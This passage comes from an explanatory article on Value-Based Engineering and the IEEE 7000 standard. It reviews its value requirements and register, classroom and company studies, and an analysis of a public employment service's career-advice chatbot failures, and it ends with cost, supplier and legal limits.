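The team would set the threshold when it writes the EVR and test against it once the control is in place. Spiekermann and Winkler consider thresholds important because many European companies claim to obtain informed consent with long legal texts that hardly anyone understands. If a company has agreed with its stakeholders on what counts as "comprehensible", it can't weaken that standard so easily later.

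An EVR can take one of three paths. The first needs no engineering, because management can act directly. The fashion shop has to hire enough staff to answer customers' calls for help, and the start-up has to find specialists who will treat poor patients at an affordable price. Without them, its database would do nothing for equality. Informed consent also depends partly on management, since clear wording helps little if the company doesn't want to admit what it does with the data.

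The second path is the standard risk-based design, which includes the analysis of threats and controls shown in the table. In 2021 Spiekermann allowed an agile route for values such as compassion, but the 2022 version omits it, and both of its technical paths are risk-based.

The third path is for systems or values that need special care, such as when people's health is at stake or the law requires an impact assessment. The start-up's consent form would belong here because the GDPR treats health data as sensitive. The team first asks what would happen to each group of stakeholders if the EVR were not met. The worse the damage, the stronger the control should be. The team also considers how likely each threat is and records the risk that remains. Engineers can sometimes calculate the probability of a security failure, but nobody can do this reliably for a threat such as a loss of trust between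 doctors. Spiekermann and Winkler therefore settle for judging whether a threat is realistic. In the handbook, Spiekermann presents this more demanding path as VBE's addition to IEEE 7000.

On either technical path, the team adds the controls to the product's functional requirements, then builds and tests prototypes. It keeps monitoring the product after release, because people use products in ways nobody planned. Spiekermann's example is Facebook's "like" button, which the company introduced so people could encourage their friends, but which turned out to feed envy and addiction as well. Under VBE, avoiding envy would become a new value for the system, and the team would write EVRs for it. She says the standard gives little guidance on this stage.

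### The Value Register and the quality of the result

The Value Register links all of this with a numbering system, so that anyone can trace a control back to the value it serves. Spiekermann and Winkler also want the register to record which stakeholders took part, where they disagreed, which executives endorsed the priorities and which engineers accepted a given level of risk. They contrast this with Volkswagen, where it took months to find out who had decided to build the software that produced misleading emissions figures. They also expect people to be more careful when they have to sign their names, and suggest that the team should reconsider any decision nobody will sign for.

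As under any process standard, a team could document every step and still consult the wrong people or rank the values badly. Spiekermann's best reply is that traceable decisions and testable EVRs make such mistakes easier to find. An outsider who thinks the consent form is poor can look up the threshold and see whether the team set it too low or failed to meet it.

But the test covers only what the team wrote into the EVR. A patient might understand the form perfectly and still agree only because she needs a doctor that day. Spiekermann and Winkler list truly voluntary consent as a separate EVR for the start-up, though it is much harder to quantify.

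Spiekermann admits that nobody can measure ethical success precisely. A company can't count the security breaches it avoided, and she asks how anyone would measure whether a platform promotes knowledge when critics dispute whether even Wikipedia does. In 2020 she and Winkler recommended collecting people's accounts of their experiences with the system. They also proposed an "ethical maturity" level, based on how many groups of core values the engineers had addressed. This would measure effort more than results, and a company could score well by addressing a dozen values badly. Spiekermann and Winkler accept the emphasis on effort because they think engineers deserve to be called ethical if they sincerely try to create good qualities and prevent bad ones. That may be fair to engineers, but patients also need to know whether the platform treats them well.

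## What classroom studies and company projects have shown

Most of the numbers published about VBE come from a single set of student work. Over two semesters, 71 master's students of information systems each planned one of three products: a smart teddy bear for children aged two to nine, an app for managing bike couriers, or the Viennese telemedicine platform, which the start-up's chief executive presented in person. The 12 students on the courier app and the 24 on the teddy bear worked alone, while the 35 on telemedicine worked in 18 teams. Kathrin Bednar and Spiekermann analysed the resulting 54 sets of answers in two papers.

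The first paper, *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, covers the students' answers to VBE's three ethical questions. They wrote down 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 were about values or virtues. Bednar and Spiekermann compared these with the eleven themes of the Jobin survey. The answers for each product covered all eleven, except that transparency was missing for the teddy bear and environmental sustainability was missing for telemedicine.

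This supports Spiekermann's view that a team can start without a list and still find most of what is on it. But the result pools the answers of at least a dozen students or teams per product, and a company usually has only one team, which would probably miss more. The gaps are also awkward for her view. One concerns privacy in the smart toy, which may carry a microphone and a camera, so parents have good reason to ask what it records. The other concerns the environment. Environmental values made up only 1.1 percent of the value ideas across all three products, although the students could have thought of electronic waste or the emissions from AI features. Anyone comparing the answers with the Jobin themes would have seen both gaps at once. Bednar and Spiekermann accept that lists could serve as a checklist.

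### Ethical questions and product roadmaps

In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared the ethical questions with product roadmapping, the common practice of planning features from technology trends, competitors and presumed customer needs. The students first made a roadmap. Some weeks later, after six hours of teaching on the three ethical theories, they answered the ethical questions about the same product. The researchers counted an idea from the second task only if the student or team had not mentioned it in the first.

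| Average per student or team | Roadmap | Ethical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Value ideas | 5.39 | 17.78 |
| Possible harms | 0 | 10.02 |
| Stakeholder groups mentioned | 2.33 | 4.94 |
| Classes of value covered (such as technical or social) | 2.09 | 4.30 |
| Originality score | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The students also thought of different kinds of values when they answered the ethical questions. On the roadmaps, 62 percent of the value ideas were technical, such as ease of use or IT security. With the ethical questions, 5 percent were technical, and about half concerned individuals, for example their free time or control over their lives. The question about character produced 44 of the 47 virtues in the data. It also led to concerns that would be unlikely to come up in a feature plan, such as whether patients who can always reach a doctor online will become impatient.

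The originality score measures how rare a student's ideas were. For each of a student's ideas, the researchers calculated the share of participants who had it. They then averaged these shares and subtracted the average from 1. Suppose ten students plan a toy, and one of them lists ease of use, privacy and patience. Eight of the ten list ease of use, six list privacy, and only she lists patience. The shares are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.5, so her score is 0.5. A score of 0.60 means that, on average, 40 percent of the participants had each of the student's ideas.

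A rare idea scores well whether or not it is good, so a student who worried that the teddy bear would upset the family dog would score very well. Leaving out repeats probably raised the second score too, because it removed some of the most common ideas from the second set. For example, a student who had put ease of use on her roadmap could not count it again under the ethical questions.

The comparison of harms is the weakest of the five. Students doing the ethical task had to write down harms, vices and principles that the product might undermine. The roadmapping task covered technology, competition and user needs, so students had little reason to mention harms. The ethical task also required students to name the value behind each idea, which makes the difference in value ideas less surprising. A fairer test would have had students write a roadmap and list its risks.

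The order of the tasks is a further problem, because every student reached the ethical questions after more teaching and after already thinking about the product once. This may have helped them, or they may have used up their easiest ideas on the roadmap. Bednar and Spiekermann acknowledge that they did not randomize the order and ask readers to interpret the statistics cautiously. The three ethical questions also came in a fixed order. The utilitarian question came first and produced 9.33 new value ideas on average, followed by the virtue question with 5.94 and the duty question with 2.50. But a value that had come up under one question was not counted again under the next.

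Some of the published summaries report a larger advantage for the ethical approach than the table does. In their discussion, Bednar and Spiekermann wrote that it produced 23 value ideas on average, more than four times the roadmap's five. That average fits a count that includes repeats (1,264 ideas divided by 54). Without repeats, the ratio is about 3.3. In their 2022 article, Spiekermann and Winkler wrote that VBE detects ten times more harms than ordinary development does, citing an earlier working paper by Bednar and Spiekermann. The published data can't support this ratio, because the baseline number of harms is zero. The figure may be the average of ten harms per student or team.

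Even so, the ethical questions clearly got students to think about matters that their roadmaps had left out. Bednar and Spiekermann chose roadmaps as the comparison because companies use them. In an industry survey they cite, 89 percent of product managers listed maintaining the roadmap among their activities. But hardly anyone defends a roadmap as a way of doing ethics. Spiekermann's main claim is that exploring the context works better than starting from a value list, and neither paper has a group that worked from a list. Students who were given the eleven themes and told to look for harms might have found just as many.

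Finding a harm also did little to change the students' minds. In *Bridging ethics and technology design*, her doctoral thesis on the same three products, Bednar (2023) examined whether the students would invest in the product they had analysed. They stayed optimistic and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written, which Bednar attributes to a bias in favour of new technology. VBE requires an organization to consider dropping a project, which will presumably be harder for managers who have already spent a year's budget on it than for these students, who had no money in the product.

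### A test of the standard's concept of value

In *A Concept for Evaluating Value-oriented Frameworks in Software Engineering*, a thesis that Spiekermann supervised, Winkler (2023) explains why better evidence is scarce. To compare two design methods properly, researchers would have to build the same software twice, once with each method. Winkler writes that nobody has done this. It would be expensive, and the two teams would differ in skill and motivation anyway. He suggests judging the system requirements that each method produces, before anyone writes the software. Judges would rate how each requirement affects individuals, society, the economy, the environment and the technology itself.

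Winkler tried this in an online experiment with 293 people, most of them students. They imagined that only one navigation app existed and wrote down what its developers should never forget. He randomly assigned each person to think in terms of goals, needs, human values, user requirements or "material values", the concept from Scheler that he finds in IEEE 7000. The material values group produced fewer functional requirements (things the app should do) than the groups that thought about goals or user requirements.

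A shorter list of functions may be better, so that isn't necessarily a bad result. Random assignment makes the experiment's design cleaner than the classroom study's, but the experiment tests only a definition. Participants didn't answer ethical questions, meet other stakeholders or rank anything.

Winkler also compared IEEE 7000 with VSD on paper. He thinks IEEE 7000 has the firmer basis in ethics and makes it easier to trace a requirement back to a value. He finds VSD more sophisticated at identifying stakeholders and studying how people will use a system. His praise for VSD is somewhat more credible because he sat on the group that wrote IEEE 7000.

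### Company projects

In the telemedicine project, students found 54 ways the platform could violate values and 63 values it could promote. By then the start-up had already fixed its business purpose, and Spiekermann and Winkler report that its management was not very willing to change it. They conclude that VBE should begin in a product's earliest phase. It can also work for an existing system, but the owner must be prepared to invest heavily, because the analysis often leads to a different architecture. This is a serious limitation, because much engineering work is on existing systems.

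Spiekermann also worked with Yoma, a UNICEF platform where young people can build skills and find work. In a debriefing interview, its chief technology officer estimated that VBE would change 80 to 85 percent of the way a team designs a system. He said he would "definitely use it again" because it served stakeholders, whereas a founder's own ideas normally dominate. His estimate suggests that the method did more than add paperwork, but would be expensive to adopt. He was speaking to Spiekermann, who had devised the method, so his assessment may have been generous.

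In a more recent case, the Austrian IT consultancy msg Plaut is developing an operations management system with a built-in AI assistant for Austria's largest private education provider. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, Svenja Schröder, the consultancy's head of requirements engineering, describes a series of workshops based on the standard. She says they helped the team anticipate risks and examine the underlying business model, and built trust with the client's works council, which represents its employees. The client valued the chance to talk openly about its worries.

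Schröder gives no figures and does not name any feature that changed because of the workshops. She also says the workshops ensured that users would accept the system, which is hard to know while the consultancy is still developing it. The works council is the most interesting part of her account, because employees often have to use software that somebody else chose. But a consultancy could invite a works council to a workshop without following IEEE 7000.

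Other businesses have also tried the standard. *How to Turn Ethical Values Into System Requirements* (Bohr, Pautasso and Zimmermann, 2025) presents interviewees' reflections on how the standard came about and on its early adoption. Other companies can learn from such interviews what to expect, but not whether the resulting products are better for people. To find that out, someone would have to follow the products after release and compare them with similar ones.

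### The career-counselling chatbot

The largest body of real-world data comes from a career-advice chatbot that a European public employment service released in early 2024. It was built on OpenAI's ChatGPT and connected to databases of jobs and courses. Users soon complained about false information and biased answers, particularly on gender. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, including Spiekermann, used VBE's vocabulary to work out what had gone wrong.

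The researchers began with all 16,908 conversations from February and March 2024. Many users were only playing with the chatbot, such as by asking it how to make lasagna. The researchers filtered out as many of these conversations as they could, which left 1,863. From these they selected the 187 in which users had disclosed something sensitive, such as an illness, a disability or financial distress. Five researchers read a random sample of conversations and identified nine values that mattered in them. A smaller team then checked all 593 chatbot replies in the 187 conversations against these values.

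The team found 32 kinds of failure. The most common ones concerned "attentivity", or keeping track of the conversation, which went wrong in about 26 percent of cases. After one user said they no longer wanted to be a teacher, the chatbot suggested teaching. Problems with clarity were the least common, at 6 percent. The failures the team recorded under "prudence" included suggesting a career in dietetics to an overweight person and assuming that a user interested in nursing was a woman.

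This level of detail helps engineers because different failures need different repairs. Stricter instructions to the model might fix an overly formal tone, while a wrong address may come from the database. Engineers could not tell from a general commitment to "responsible AI" whether to check the instructions or the database.

The study is less convincing on bias. Motnikar and colleagues argue that the public's complaint about gender breaks down into problems of prudence, helpfulness, courtesy and coherence. But if the chatbot recommended nursing to women more often than to men, each reply could look sensible on its own, and the bias would appear only when someone compared many conversations. The team could hardly have checked for this, because the service collected no demographic data beyond what users typed. An engineer who started from fairness, which is on almost every value list, would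 know to make that comparison.

Privacy is not among the nine values either, although users told the chatbot about their health and their money problems. The team assessed only the chatbot's replies, not what the service did with the conversations. Jobseekers might well have raised privacy if they had been interviewed. The researchers chose the values themselves after the chatbot's release, whereas VBE would have stakeholders name them before anyone builds the system.

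Nobody coded the same replies with an existing list for comparison, but Motnikar and colleagues do relate their results to one, the rule that a language model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They find that their nine values are consistent with this rule and add detail to it, for example by separating advice that fits the request from advice that is realistic. This seems to support filling in a list more than doing without one. The failure rates are dated because the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which much stronger models have since replaced.

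### Cost, partners and legal status

A typical product now combines services from several suppliers, and Spiekermann and Winkler concede that many suppliers will not open their systems to inspection. A company that follows the standard then has to find another supplier or build the component itself. Spiekermann and Winkler had already listed responsibility in such "hardly controllable ecosystems" among the challenges for VBE in their 2020 paper. The employment service would have had this problem with its chatbot, since OpenAI does not let ordinary customers inspect how it trained the model behind ChatGPT. A public agency can't realistically build its own language model, so under a strict reading of the standard, the service might have had to go without a chatbot.

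VBE also needs patient investors, and Spiekermann and Winkler doubt that all investors will pay to benefit stakeholders. They argue that the investment lasts longer in return but give no financial figures. Winkler also cites Brent Mittelstadt, who doubts that companies that prize efficiency, speed and profit will meaningfully apply such methods.

Staffing is another obstacle. Winkler says it is unclear where companies would find or train a Value Lead who knows engineering, management and ethics and is good with people. He also considers the role too powerful, because the same person helps to identify and rank the values, negotiates compromises and writes the record. If the Value Lead misreads a stakeholder, the record may contain the same mistake. Winkler thinks only sophisticated development teams should attempt the standard, but ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) offer it to organizations of all sizes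 and types. They also say it works with agile methods, in which teams build software in short cycles with little paperwork, but Winkler knew of no worked-out way to combine them.

Companies that find all this too demanding can ignore the standard, because its use is voluntary. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) compares it with other AI frameworks and rates the IEEE 7000 series as clear on data and training but only partial on deployment and on monitoring after release. These ratings are one author's judgment, and he uses them to argue for his own framework. His rating for training is surprisingly high, given that IEEE 7000 excludes specific guidance on designing algorithms. On monitoring, he agrees with Spiekermann, who also finds that the standard contains little about the time after release.

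The European Union's AI Act is binding and requires conformity assessments, human oversight and detailed documentation for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Motnikar and colleagues suggest that their approach can help developers comply with the Act, but they did not test it against the Act's requirements. A Value Register could probably supply part of the documentation, but the company would still have to check the Act's other requirements separately.
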